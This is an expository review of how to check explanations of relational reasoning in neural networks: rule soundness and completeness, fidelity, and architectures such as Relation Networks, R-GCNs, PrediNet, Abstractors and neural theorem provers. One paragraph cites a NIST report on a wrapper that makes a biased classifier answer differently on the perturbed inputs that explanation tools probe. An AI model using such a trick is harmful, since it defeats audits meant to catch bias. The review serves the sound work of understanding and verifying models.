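# Human-Checkable Explanations of Relational Reasoning in Neural Networks

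## Relational reasoning and what it means to check an explanation of it

Relational reasoning means drawing conclusions from how things are related rather than from their individual properties. If Ann is a parent of Ben and Ben is a parent of Carl, then Ann is Carl's grandparent, whatever else is true of them. Neural networks do this kind of reasoning in many tasks, such as filling in missing links in large collections of facts, comparing the positions of objects in a picture, and answering questions about families and routes. They do it by arithmetic on hidden vectors, the lists of numbers that represent an object, a pair of objects or a word between the network's input and output, so a trained network contains no readable line stating that a parent of a parent is a grandparent.

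An explanation supplies such a line from outside, for example as a rule or a path that a person can read. Checking the explanation takes more than reading it, and people who call an explanation "correct" may mean either that the network got the answer right or that the explanation matches what the network does. A small example shows the difference.

### One diagnosis, worked by hand

Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, use a medical record of five lines:

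```
hasSymptom(alice, fever)
indicativeOf(fever, flu)
indicativeOf(fever, tuberculosis)
contact(alice, bob)
diagnose(bob, flu)
```

Each line is a fact, meaning a predicate (a named property or relation) applied to particular things. The order inside the brackets matters, so contact(alice, bob) and contact(bob, alice) are different facts, and neither implies the other. A predicate can also take a single thing, as in Doctor(alice). A finite set of facts is a dataset. Drawing each thing as a dot and each two-place fact as a labelled arrow turns the dataset into a knowledge graph, which here has five dots and five arrows.

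Now suppose that a network trained to suggest diagnoses receives this dataset and predicts one new fact, diagnose(alice, flu). Why flu? The obvious explanation is that alice has a fever and that fever indicates flu. As a rule it looks like this:

```
diagnose(x, y) ← hasSymptom(x, z) ∧ indicativeOf(z, y)
```

The letters x, y and z are variables, and ∧ means "and". The body of the rule, to the right of the arrow, is its condition, and the head, to the left, is its conclusion. The rule means that if x has a symptom z, and z indicates y, then x is diagnosed with y. Rules of this kind make up Datalog, a simple logical language that database researchers have long used to derive new facts from old ones.

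A person can apply the rule by hand, looking for ways to replace the variables with items from the dataset so that every condition in the body becomes a fact on the list. If x is alice, z is fever and y is flu, both conditions are on the list, and the rule yields diagnose(alice, flu), which the network also predicts. But y can also be tuberculosis, because indicativeOf(fever, tuberculosis) is on the list. The rule then yields diagnose(alice, tuberculosis), which the network does not predict, so the rule does not correctly describe what the network is doing.

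The failure has a name. Write T_r(D) for the facts that a rule r derives from a dataset D in one round of application, and T_M(D) for the facts that a model M predicts from the same dataset. The rule is *sound* for the model if

T_r(D) ⊆ T_M(D) for every dataset D.

In words: whatever the rule derives, the network predicts as well, on any dataset anyone could write down. Alice's record is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to sink the rule. *Completeness* is the reverse inclusion, and it usually concerns a whole set of rules R:

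T_M(D) ⊆ T_R(D) for every dataset D.

A rule set is complete if every prediction the network makes follows from at least one rule in the set. A rule set that is both sound and complete is *faithful*, meaning that it gives exactly the network's output on every dataset.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. An empty set of rules is sound for every network because it derives nothing that could be wrong, and a set that derives every conceivable fact is complete for every network. The definitions respond to a complaint by Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), who observed in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* that researchers extracting rules from networks often claimed without justification that the rules "approximate" or "explain" the model, and judged the rules by looking them over. The crude fever rule would do well in such an inspection because it is short,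 makes medical sense, and produces the prediction in question.

Wang and colleagues offer a better one:

```
diagnose(x, y) ← hasSymptom(x, z) ∧ indicativeOf(z, y)
                 ∧ contact(x, u) ∧ diagnose(u, y)
```

Alice now gets a diagnosis of flu because she has a fever and has met bob, who has flu. She does not get a diagnosis of tuberculosis, because nobody she has met has it. The rule and the network agree on this dataset, but that is weaker than soundness, which covers every dataset. They may well disagree on others. For instance, a DRUM network, the type that Wang and colleagues study, can require contact with two flu patients where this rule requires only one.

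Plain Datalog also cannot faithfully describe a network that drops a prediction when given more facts. Datalog is *monotonic*, which means that adding facts to a dataset never removes a conclusion. If we add a negative flu test to alice's record, the rule still yields flu, even if the network no longer predicts it.

### Why a list of important parts is not enough

Many methods for explaining neural networks give each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. These scores can work well when the parts act separately, as when a lender's model rejects an applicant for low income. Relations are harder to explain because the explanation has to identify several things and how they connect.

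The variable y occurs twice in the body of the better rule, so the disease that the fever indicates must be the same disease that the contact has. Changing the last condition to diagnose(u, w) would let the contact have any disease. The new rule mentions the same predicates and matches the same facts about alice and bob, but it yields tuberculosis again, since fever indicates tuberculosis and bob has a disease. A list that marked fever, bob and flu as important would fit both rules equally well, so a reader could not use it to tell which rule the network resembles.

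Pictures raise the same difficulty. *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) discusses a network that sorts images into teapots and vases. Such networks are commonly explained with a heatmap, which colours each pixel by its contribution to the answer. But teapots and vases can share parts, including handles and spouts, and may differ in how those parts are arranged. In the paper's example, the object is a teapot because the spout is to the right of the handle. A heatmap can highlight the spout and the handle, but it cannot show that one must be to the right of the other. Finzel and colleagues note that the example explanation is itself limited to teapots that face right. An earlier paper, *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (2019), concluded that visual explanations of relational concepts need words or logical rules beside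 them.

Relations also make testing harder. A network with thirteen yes-or-no inputs has 8,192 possible combinations of values, and a computer can try them all. The number of possible datasets of facts is unlimited, because one can always add another patient to a dataset.

### Agreement on tests and agreement everywhere

In practice, many explanations come with a score instead of a proof. The score is usually some version of *fidelity*, the share of tested inputs on which the explanation gives the same output as the network. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) measured fidelity for decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple tests. Its program, TREPAN, queried a trained network and built a tree that imitated the answers. On a set of 303 heart-disease cases, the tree agreed with its network 94.1% of the time and was correct 81.8% of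 the time.

Fidelity and accuracy are separate quantities, and either can be higher. On a set of DNA sequences, the same program produced trees with an accuracy of 87.6% and a fidelity of 85.7%, so the trees must have correctly classified some sequences that the network got wrong. Those disagreements help the trees classify DNA but make them worse descriptions of the network.

A fidelity figure for relational predictions also means little unless one knows which facts the tester counted and how many of them the network predicted. Suppose the network's only prediction in alice's example is diagnose(alice, flu). The example has five things, which form 25 ordered pairs, so there are 25 conceivable diagnose facts, most of them meaningless, like diagnose(flu, bob). The crude fever rule disagrees with the network only on alice's tuberculosis, so its fidelity is 24 out of 25, or 96%. An empty set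 of rules, which derives nothing, misses only alice's flu and also scores 96%. If the tester counts only the four pairs of a person and a disease, both scores fall to 75%.

A perfect score covers only the inputs tested. If every patient with a fever in the test set has met people with each of the diseases that fever indicates, the crude rule and the better one give identical outputs, and the score can't distinguish them. The test set needs a record like alice's, with a possible disease that none of her contacts has.

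A developer can also create this gap deliberately. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, describes an attack on tools that explain a decision by sending the system slightly altered copies of the input and recording its answers. The developer builds a wrapper around a biased classifier that keeps its decisions on ordinary data but changes its answers on the altered copies. The tool then fits its explanation to behaviour that occurs only on those copies.

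Soundness and completeness close this gap because they are defined over every dataset, including ones nobody thought of. Proving them requires access to the network's weights and often a restricted kind of network. Disproving either is much easier because one dataset that violates it is enough.

Explanations also differ in scope. Phillips and colleagues follow common usage in calling an explanation *local* if it accounts for a single prediction or a small group of them, and *global* if it describes the whole model. A rule can serve as either. The better medical rule is a claim about all patients when its variables are left in, and it accounts for one prediction when they are replaced with alice, fever, bob and flu. Readers can go wrong when they generalize from a local explanation. "Alice has a fever, and fever indicates flu" fits her diagnosis, but the general rule it suggests is the one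 that produced the tuberculosis diagnosis. Completeness helps here because it ensures that every prediction has a rule that accounts for it.

### Three questions about an explanation

With these terms in hand it is possible to split the vague question of whether an explanation is correct. There are three things to ask:

1. Is the answer right?
2. Does the explanation describe what the network does?
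3. Can the intended reader carry out the check, with the time and knowledge they have?

Phillips and colleagues make nearly the same division, separating "decision accuracy" from "explanation accuracy", and both from whether an explanation is "meaningful" to the people who receive it. The wording above is slightly stricter in its last part, because a reader may understand an explanation and still have no way to test it.

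An explanation can let people confirm that an answer is right without revealing anything about the network that produced it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) gave online participants mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was the true exit. An "AI", which was in fact simulated, suggested an exit, and in some conditions participants also saw a highlighted path leading to it. The researchers drew the paths themselves, using a valid path when the suggestion was right and one that cut through a wall when it was wrong. Participants could confirm that an exit was right by following the path from the start and checking that it crossed no walls, but they learned nothing about how a network works, because there was no network. If a real network had picked the right exit by a lucky guess, the same path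 would have confirmed the answer just as well.

Evidence of this sort is a *certificate*, which makes an answer quick to check however it was found. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) compares the maze path with certificates in the theory of computation. Suppose we want to colour the points of a network diagram with three colours so that no two joined points match. Finding out whether this is possible may take a search that grows exponentially with the size of the diagram, but we can check a proposed colouring by looking at each line once.

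A certificate supports one claim, and an invalid certificate often does not show that the claim is false. Fok and Weld point out that a path through a wall does not show that the exit is unreachable, since a legal path may exist elsewhere. If the task is to name the nearest of several exits, a valid path to one of them does little to verify the answer, because the reader would need the shortest path to each.

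Some relational questions have certificates. Two parent facts, which a reader can look up, prove that Ann is Carl's grandparent, because everyone agrees on what a grandparent is. The diagnosis that Alice has flu has no such certificate. A reader who finds all four facts that the better rule requires has shown that the rule yields the diagnosis and, if someone has proved the rule sound, that the network predicts it. Alice may still not have flu, because people with a fever who have met a flu patient sometimes have something else. Most of the missing facts that networks predict in knowledge graphs are likewise reasonable guesses from incomplete data, which the known facts cannot prove.

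The opposite case, in which an explanation is true of the network but the network's answers are wrong, has occurred in experiments. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, trained graph neural networks, which update each node's hidden vector from those of its neighbours, on LUBM, a benchmark about universities. The networks averaged 91.5% accuracy on the test set. However, one of the rules that Morris and Horrocks proved sound had an empty body, meaning it had no conditions, and it classed everything as a publication, including professors and departments.

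The rule arose because publications in LUBM have no incoming links, so the networks had to recognise them from almost no evidence. These networks also had no negative weights, so further evidence could never count against the label. The rule describes the network exactly, even though it is absurd as a claim about universities. It is probably the most useful thing to know for somebody deciding whether to use that network, and it could not be inferred from the 91.5% test score.

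That rule also takes little effort to understand, but other explanations can take more. Vasconcelos and colleagues presented some of their paths in words ("left, up, right, up...") instead of as a highlighted line. The content is the same, but the reader has to map each word onto the maze, which is hard work in a grid of 25 by 25 cells. The reader's knowledge matters as much as the time required. A doctor can judge whether a fever and contact with a flu patient are a fair basis for suspecting flu, but many patients cannot. Phillips and colleagues add that accuracy can conflict with the reader's needs, since detail that makes an account of the system more exact may also make it too difficult for its intended audience.

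Researchers disagree about how much weight each question deserves. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision it hardly matters whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer, so long as it lets a person verify the answer. On this view, a made-up justification is good enough if a person can check it, but the full list of weights in a large linear model is not, because it is completely faithful to the model without helping anyone verify the answer. They base this partly on a review of user studies, in which explanations of the model's process rarely helped people make better decisions.

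The argument is hard to fault for mazes, but it covers only single decisions. Fok and Weld allow that faithful explanations may also help with debugging a system or predicting how it will generalise. A valid path through one maze does not guarantee that the network will solve the next, and Wang and colleagues want guarantees because people may apply extracted rules in safety-critical settings or to meet legal duties to explain. The argument also assumes that a certificate is available. For alice, there is none until a laboratory test comes back, and until then her doctor can check at most whether the network's suggestion rests on grounds that a doctor would accept.

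## Networks that hold relations in hidden vectors

Alice's doctor would want to know whether the network took her contact with bob into account, and whether it matched his disease to one that her fever suggests. Whether the doctor can find out depends on where in its computation the network compares two things, and on what trace of the comparison remains. Since 2017, researchers have built several kinds of network with a part dedicated to such comparisons. Most of these researchers wanted better answers from less data, and a few also hoped that people could read the result.

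### Comparing every pair

The simplest of these designs is the Relation Network, which Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*. Its input is a set of objects o₁ to oₙ, each of them a list of numbers, and its output is

```
RN(O) = f( Σ g(oᵢ, oⱼ) )      summed over all pairs i, j
```

Both g and f are multilayer perceptrons, which alternate weighted sums with a simple nonlinear step. The Relation Network applies g to every pair of objects, adds the resulting vectors, and passes the total to f, which produces the answer. Because all pairs share one g, the network has to learn a comparison such as "same size as" only once.

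Santoro and colleagues call the output of g a "relation", but in their main experiment it is a vector of 256 numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning. The "objects" are also loosely defined. For pictures, a convolutional network, which scans an image with small learned filters, first produces a coarse grid, and each grid cell counts as an object. A cell might contain a sphere, half a cube or only background.

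In 2017, a model with a Relation Network correctly answered 95.5% of the questions in CLEVR, a benchmark about computer-drawn scenes of simple solids. People scored 92.6%, and the best earlier model trained on the same information scored 68.5%. Santoro and colleagues also made a simpler dataset that separates relational questions from the rest. On it, a convolutional network with a Relation Network on top exceeded 94% on both kinds of question, while one with a plain perceptron on top reached only 63% on the relational ones.

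They suggested that networks without a relational part might be completely incapable of such tasks. That now looks too strong, since *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that ordinary convolutional networks can learn to tell same from different when they train across many tasks. The CLEVR score also made the design look somewhat better than it was. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) notes that a CLEVR object carries less than 7 bits of relevant information, and that Relation Networks did worse on more complex data.

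Summing the outputs of g hides which pair an answer rested on. Suppose there are three pairs and g gives each a single number. The scores could be (2, 0, 0), where one pair supplied everything, or (1, 1, 0), where two pairs contributed equally. Both add up to 2, so the total can't be used to tell the two cases apart, and f receives the same input and gives the same answer in each.

A user with access to the network can record g's outputs before the network adds them, but an 8-by-8 grid has 4,096 ordered pairs, each with its own 256 numbers. Even with only three pairs, the scores must be interpreted carefully. Suppose f answers "yes" whenever the total is at least 2, and the scores are (2, 2, 0). Removing any one pair leaves the answer at "yes", so someone who tested the pairs by removing them one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

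In one experiment, the relations were readable in the network's output. Santoro and colleagues simulated ten balls on a table, some joined by invisible springs or rods, and trained a Relation Network to output whether each pair was connected. It got every connection right in 93% of the test scenes. Anyone can check these outputs against the simulation, because the training data labeled the connections and the network was trained to output them. When the task was only to count the connected groups, the network did about as well (95%), but its output didn't show anything it had computed about individual pairs.

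### Passing messages along labelled edges

A Relation Network has to find out which objects are related. A graph neural network receives that information in its input, as the arrows of a graph, and in each layer it updates every node from its neighbours:

```
hᵢ' = σ( Σ g(hᵢ, hⱼ) )        summed over the neighbours j of node i
```

Here hᵢ is the hidden vector of node i before the update, and hᵢ' is the vector after it. The terms in the sum are called messages, and σ is a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After two layers, a node's vector can reflect information from nodes two arrows away.

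In a knowledge graph the arrows have different labels, and being someone's contact should not have the same effect as being someone's symptom. Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*, therefore gave each relation r its own weight matrix Wᵣ. Their network, the R-GCN, computes

```
hᵢ' = σ( Σᵣ Σⱼ (1/c) Wᵣ hⱼ  +  W₀ hᵢ )
```

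where j runs over the neighbours that node i has under relation r, and c is usually their number, so that the network averages over them. W₀ carries over the node's own vector. Each relation also has an inverse with a separate matrix, so messages can travel against the arrows.

Alice's record is small enough to work through with hand-picked weights. Each item has a vector of two numbers, the first for flu and the second for tuberculosis. Flu starts as (1, 0), tuberculosis as (0, 1), and everything else as (0, 0). With suitable matrices, the first layer turns fever into (1, 1), since it indicates both diseases, and bob into (1, 0), since he has flu. In the second layer, alice receives (1, 1) from fever and (1, 0) from bob, and her vector becomes (2, 1).

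Schlichtkrull and colleagues predict missing facts by scoring candidates with DistMult. It multiplies the vectors of the two things coordinate by coordinate, weights each product by a number specific to the relation, and adds the results. If every weight is 1, diagnose(alice, flu) scores 2 and diagnose(alice, tuberculosis) scores 1. With a cut-off of 2, the network predicts flu and not tuberculosis, as does the better rule from the previous section.

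Now add the fact that alice has also met carol, who has no diagnosis. The average over alice's contacts falls to (0.5, 0), her vector becomes (1.5, 1), and the flu prediction disappears. The rule still derives flu, so it is not sound for this network. Nobody would have guessed that from the vector (2, 1), although here the two coordinates have names. In a trained R-GCN they have none. (Whether any useful rule is sound for a trained R-GCN is a separate matter, and the findings, which come later, are discouraging.)

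A user of an R-GCN can see the arrows and look up which matrix belongs to which relation, but it is much harder to see what a matrix does to a message. To save parameters, Schlichtkrull and colleagues often built all the matrices of a layer as weighted mixtures of a few shared ones, so even the matrix for "contact" is made of parts that other relations also use. DistMult gives the same score when the two things in a relation are swapped, so diagnose(flu, alice) also scores 2.

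### PrediNet and its unnamed relations

In *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture*, Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues (2019) objected that objects and relations in Relation Networks and similar designs are "smeared across the embedding vector". They wanted something closer to logic, so their network, PrediNet, keeps each comparison in a separate place.

PrediNet works on a picture that a convolutional network has already divided into 25 patches, each described by 32 learned features and two coordinates for its position. It has 32 parallel units called heads, and each head goes through the same steps:

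1. It assigns weights to the patches twice over and takes two weighted averages, E₁ and E₂. If the weights concentrate on single objects, these are descriptions of two objects.
2. It multiplies both by a matrix W, which all heads share, to get sixteen numbers for each.
3. It subtracts one result from the other: D = E₁W − E₂W.
4. It attaches the positions of E₁ and E₂ to the sixteen differences.

PrediNet concatenates its heads' outputs into a vector of 640 numbers, which a small perceptron turns into an answer. Different pairs are never added together before they reach the perceptron, so the problem with (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) does not arise in PrediNet's own output. Each difference also translates into a statement of the form "the distance between this thing and that thing in dimension 5 is 0.3".

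The design improved accuracy on the Relations Game, a set of tasks in which a network judges whether a relation holds among shapes on a 3-by-3 grid. PrediNet scored 100% at spotting two identical objects with shapes not seen in training, while a Relation Network scored 73.2%. In a harder task, the object in the top row must also appear in the bottom row, beside two objects that differ from each other. PrediNet scored 95.4% on this task, the best perceptron 84.4%, and the Relation Network 55.0%, barely above chance.

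Shanahan and colleagues mapped the attention weights to see where the network's heads attended. Most heads concentrated on the centres of objects, though some picked out corners or halves, and others spread over the background. The researchers could also partly interpret individual heads. For a task about matching colours and shapes, they plotted each head's outputs along the two directions in which those outputs varied most. In some heads, differences in colour lay along one direction and differences in shape along the other. The same analysis of the whole output vector gave nothing they could interpret. A more demanding test supports their interpretation of the heads. When they deleted all the heads except those that attended to the two objects, a handful of the remaining ones was enough for full performance.

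Shanahan and colleagues took a small PrediNet with eight heads and eight relations, grouped the places it attended to into six "objects", and printed its output as 64 facts in Prolog, a logic programming language related to Datalog. They could then query the facts. For instance, they asked which relations had a small value between object 2 and any other object, and Prolog returned four answers. But the relations had only arbitrary labels, and the researchers wrote that "we lack any intuitive understanding" of what they were. PrediNet's output has a logical form but lacks grounding, the link between a symbol and what it stands for.

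### Why a single coordinate need not mean anything

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose that one linear step turns a pair of objects into two numbers, a colour difference of 3 and a shape difference of 1, and that a second linear step doubles the first number and adds the second, which gives 7. If the first step instead outputs the sum and difference of those numbers, 4 and 2, and the second step uses weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the result is still 1.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 7. The two versions give the same result for every input, but each of the new numbers mixes colour and shape. The same is possible with any invertible change of coordinates, provided the second step undoes it.

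PrediNet's equations allow such a change because only subtraction and concatenation come between the matrix W and the first weights of the output perceptron. Someone could mix the sixteen relations by altering W and adjust the perceptron's first weights to compensate, and the new network would give the same answer to every picture. Its Prolog facts would have different values, and the query for small values might return different relations, but both networks' printouts would be correct by PrediNet's definition.

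Nonlinear steps limit the argument. With a ReLU between the two steps of the example, the original and rewritten versions can give different results. For a pair with a colour difference of 1 and a shape difference of 3, the original version keeps both numbers and gives 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The rewritten version turns them into 4 and −2, the ReLU replaces −2 with 0, and the result is 6. Across a ReLU, the only changes of coordinates that can always be undone are reordering the numbers and multiplying them by positive constants. In the CLEVR version of the Relation Network, g ends in a ReLU, so its coordinates cannot be mixed freely. Each coordinate therefore has a definite role in the computation, but that role may still be a mixture of colour, size and position that has no name.

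PrediNet's relations may still be meaningful, because training may happen to settle on convenient coordinates, but nothing in the design requires it to. Changing W cannot mix one head with another, since each head has its own pair of places. This may be why Shanahan and colleagues had more success interpreting whole heads than individual relations. Their plots also used directions chosen separately for each plot, so they did not depend on any single coordinate having a meaning.

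### Passing on only similarities

Another line of work restricts what the later layers can receive. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) defines a relational bottleneck as any mechanism that passes only relations from perception to reasoning. (The Relational Bottleneck Models of November 2026 are different.) The relations are usually inner products. The network encodes two objects as vectors, multiplies them coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products, which gives a large number if the vectors are alike.

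Consider the sequence dog, cat, dog. If the encoder turns a dog into (1, 0) and a cat into (0, 1), the similarities form this table:

| | dog | cat | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cat | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence plane, car, plane gives the same nine numbers if the encoder keeps planes and cars equally distinct. CoRelNet passes only this table of numbers to its later layers. Those layers cannot distinguish dogs from planes, so anything they learn about the pattern carries over from one to the other. In one experiment that Webb and colleagues review, researchers trained networks on 5 of 100 objects and tested them on the other 95. Only a network with a bottleneck generalised well, and a Relation Network and PrediNet were among those that failed.

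Webb and colleagues blame the fact that g is unconstrained, so it can pass on details of individual objects and pick up shortcuts from the training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) similarly argues that evaluating every pair does not help with unfamiliar objects if a standard perceptron still processes each pair. The measured disadvantage is sometimes smaller. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) tested networks on visual rules kept out of training. A model built on a Relation Network did better than chance and better than a standard image network, but worse than two other designs.

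A similarity table is easier to read than anything described so far. Each row and column represents an object, and the table's size does not depend on the length of the hidden vectors. But a 1 in the table means only that the encoder rated two objects as alike, and it might have compared their colour, their shape or some blend of the two.

Webb and colleagues also say that inner products guarantee that later processing uses only relations. This guarantee is weaker when a network uses separate encoders for the two objects, as it must for one-way relations such as "greater than". If the second encoder learns to give every object the same vector, the inner product depends only on the first object, and later processing receives a property of that object instead of a relation.

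The Abstractor, from Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, puts the bottleneck into a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. In ordinary attention, each object i receives a weighted sum of the features of the other objects, with weights that come from inner products. The Abstractor keeps the weights and replaces the features:

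```
ordinary attention:   xᵢ' = Σ Rᵢⱼ v(xⱼ)
Abstractor:           Aᵢ  = Σ Rᵢⱼ sⱼ
```

Rᵢⱼ is the weight for the pair, v(xⱼ) encodes the features of object j, and sⱼ is a "symbol", a vector that identifies object j, for instance by its place in the sequence, without describing it. If the three symbols were (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), then Aᵢ would be row i of the table of weights. Altabaa and colleagues use such symbols in a proof about what the design can compute. In trained models, however, the symbols are usually learned vectors, and a further perceptron transforms the sum, so it is better to read the weights before that step. One variant also chooses each object's symbol based on its features, and Altabaa and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the bottleneck.

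### Whether relational structure makes a network readable

One of the Abstractor experiments did produce relations with known meanings. In the card game SET, three cards form a set if each of four attributes (colour, number, pattern and shape) is the same on all three cards or different on all three. Altabaa and colleagues trained a separate one-head Abstractor for each attribute to judge whether two cards matched on that attribute. They then initialised a larger Abstractor with the weights of those four heads and trained it to recognise sets. It needed only somewhat more data than a perceptron given the twelve correct same-or-different judgements directly.

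The names of those relations came from the labels in the first round of training, as they did for the balls and springs. The names are certain only at the start, because further training can make a head drift from the relation it was named for. The architecture provided a convenient place for a relation but did not determine which relation would end up there.

Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, combined ordinary attention heads with relational heads that send a vector of comparisons along with each symbol. They report that the relational heads of their language model encode "human-interpretable semantic relations". The evidence they show is one dimension of the relation vector from the first of the model's 24 layers and one from the twelfth. In the first-layer dimension, the word "model" has high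 values with "state", "machine" and "mathematical".

Those words do belong together, but a shared topic is a much vaguer thing than a relation such as "is a kind of", and two chosen examples cannot show how typical they are. The later parts of the network also never receive one dimension by itself, only weighted mixtures of all of them. Altabaa and Lafferty leave it to future work to find out which computations the model actually performs. A fair test would alter the value for one pair of words and see whether the output changed as the proposed relation predicts. (Ordinary language models may contain something similar without any special design: *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that some of their early attention heads act like an Abstractor.)

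The newest results concern accuracy, but they also matter to someone choosing a design for readable relations. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) trained small language models on 10 million words and tested their grammar. The best model with relational heads scored 70.66% and the best standard transformer 68.16%, although the two also differed in some other details. Giving relational heads a larger share of the network tended to lower the score.

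At that size, there was no measurable difference in performance between heads that sent a vector of comparisons and heads that, like the Abstractor's, sent only symbols weighted by a single number for each pair. Models could therefore use the single number, which is easier to inspect than a vector, without a measurable loss. With 100 million words, however, a model that sent vectors scored higher on six of seven benchmarks than a matched model that used single numbers.

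## Networks that learn rules, and whether the extracted rules match them

PrediNet's printout had the form of logic, but nobody could say what its relations were. Another family of networks avoids this problem by starting from the predicates in the dataset and learning only how to combine them. A network that learns about diagnosis therefore does so in terms a doctor already knows, such as contact and hasSymptom. A short program can then print the result as rules.

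Translating a network into rules can lose information, because the network uses decimal weights while a rule either applies or does not. How much is lost depends on the network's design. For one of the best-known designs, the rules that survive a strict translation account for less than 7% of the network's predictions.

### Proofs with approximate matches

Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, built neural theorem provers, which imitate the way Prolog answers a question. Prolog works backwards. To find out whether Abe is Bart's grandfather, it looks for a rule with a suitable head, such as

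```
grandfatherOf(x, y) ← fatherOf(x, z) ∧ parentOf(z, y)
```

and then tries to prove the conditions in the body. If the dataset contains fatherOf(abe, homer) and parentOf(homer, bart), the proof succeeds with z as homer.

If the question uses the word grandpaOf instead, Prolog fails, because the two names differ. A neural theorem prover gives every predicate and every thing a vector, which it learns in training, and scores the match between two names as

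```
match = exp(−distance between their vectors)
```

Identical names score 1, and the score for two names falls towards 0 as their vectors move apart. A proof gets the score of its weakest match, and an answer gets the score of its best proof.

Suppose the question is grandpaOf(abe, lisa), and the dataset has the two facts above but nothing about Lisa's parents. Let the vectors of grandpaOf and grandfatherOf be 0.1 apart, and those of lisa and bart 0.3 apart. The proof then runs as follows:

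1. The question matches the head of the rule with a score of exp(−0.1) = 0.90.
2. The condition fatherOf(abe, z) matches fatherOf(abe, homer) exactly and scores 1.
3. The condition parentOf(homer, lisa) matches parentOf(homer, bart) with a score of exp(−0.3) = 0.74.

The proof scores 0.74. The prover also tries every other possible proof, including matching the question directly to fatherOf(abe, homer). If grandpaOf and fatherOf are 1.2 apart, that match scores at most 0.30, so the answer's score remains 0.74.

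This is far easier to check than a hidden vector, because a reader can see that the proof treats Lisa as if she were Bart. That substitution is harmless when inferring grandfathers, since the two are siblings. The proof doesn't show why their vectors are close, and it would look the same if they were close only because both children go to the same school. The score also doesn't show how many approximate matches a proof used, since one match of 0.74 gives the same score as five.

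The prover can learn rules as well. The user supplies a template, r(x, y) ← s(x, z) ∧ t(z, y), in which r, s and t are vectors without names, and training moves these vectors until the rule helps to prove known facts. Afterwards, a program replaces each vector with the nearest named predicate and reports the lowest of the three match scores as the rule's confidence. On a dataset about countries, one such rule was

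```
locatedIn(x, y) ← neighborOf(x, z) ∧ locatedIn(z, y)
```

with a confidence of 0.63. At least one of the learned vectors was therefore 0.46 away from the predicate that replaced it. If some other predicate were 0.5 away, the prover would accept facts with that predicate too, at a score of 0.61, and the printed rule would not mention it. Rocktäschel and Riedel correctly describe the confidence as an upper bound on the score of any proof that uses the rule. It is not the chance that the rule is true, and neighbouring countries do sometimes lie in different regions.

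A nearly perfect translation can also be useless to a reader if the predicates don't have meaningful names. On a kinship dataset with anonymised predicates, one learned rule was term15(x, y) ← term5(y, x), with a confidence of 0.98.

Approximate matching takes a lot of computation. Prolog abandons a line of proof when two names differ, but in a neural theorem prover any two names match to some degree, so the prover has to score nearly every line to the end. In *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale*, Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues (2018) report that this quickly becomes infeasible even for small datasets. They made the search manageable by following only the highest-scoring proofs.

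### Weights over candidate rules

*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) keeps the names exact and puts the uncertainty into the choice of rules. Its system, ∂ILP, generates every rule that fits a template and learns weights for choosing among them. Each rule has exactly two conditions in its body, and exactly two rules define each predicate, so the system learns one weight for each pair of rules. It converts the weights to probabilities with a softmax, applies all the pairs to the facts for a fixed number of rounds, and mixes their conclusions in proportion to these probabilities.

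∂ILP can also invent predicates. Suppose it has to define even numbers, given only which number is zero and which number follows which. One solution is

```
even(x)     ← zero(x)
even(x)     ← even(y) ∧ succ2(y, x)
succ2(x, y) ← succ(x, z) ∧ succ(z, y)
```

The predicate succ2 is not in the dataset, but the last rule defines it as two steps of succ, so a reader can look up what it means. Evans and Grefenstette concede that large programs with many invented predicates become hard to read.

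Because the system mixes the conclusions of differently weighted rules, its conclusions can differ from those of its printed rules. Suppose one pair of rules has a weight of 0.9 and another has 0.1, and some fact follows only from the lower-weighted pair. The fact has a value of 0.1 after one round. The system combines an old value a with a new value b as a + b − ab, so the fact has a value of 0.19 after two rounds and 0.52 after seven. A user who prints only the higher-weighted pair gets rules that never derive this fact, although the system now rates it more likely true than false. The mismatch disappears if training pushes one weight close to 1.

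Unlike older rule-learning programs, ∂ILP can learn from data that contains errors, and it performed reasonably with up to 20% of its training examples mislabelled. Its main drawback is the amount of memory it needs. If each of the two templates produces 1,000 candidate rules, ∂ILP has to weigh a million pairs. This restricted Evans and Grefenstette to small problems and to predicates with at most two arguments.

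### Following arrows with matrices

Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, gave up most of this generality to handle larger datasets. Their system, Neural LP, learns only chains, which are rules where each condition starts from the thing that the previous condition reached:

```
diagnose(x, y) ← contact(x, z) ∧ diagnose(z, y)
```

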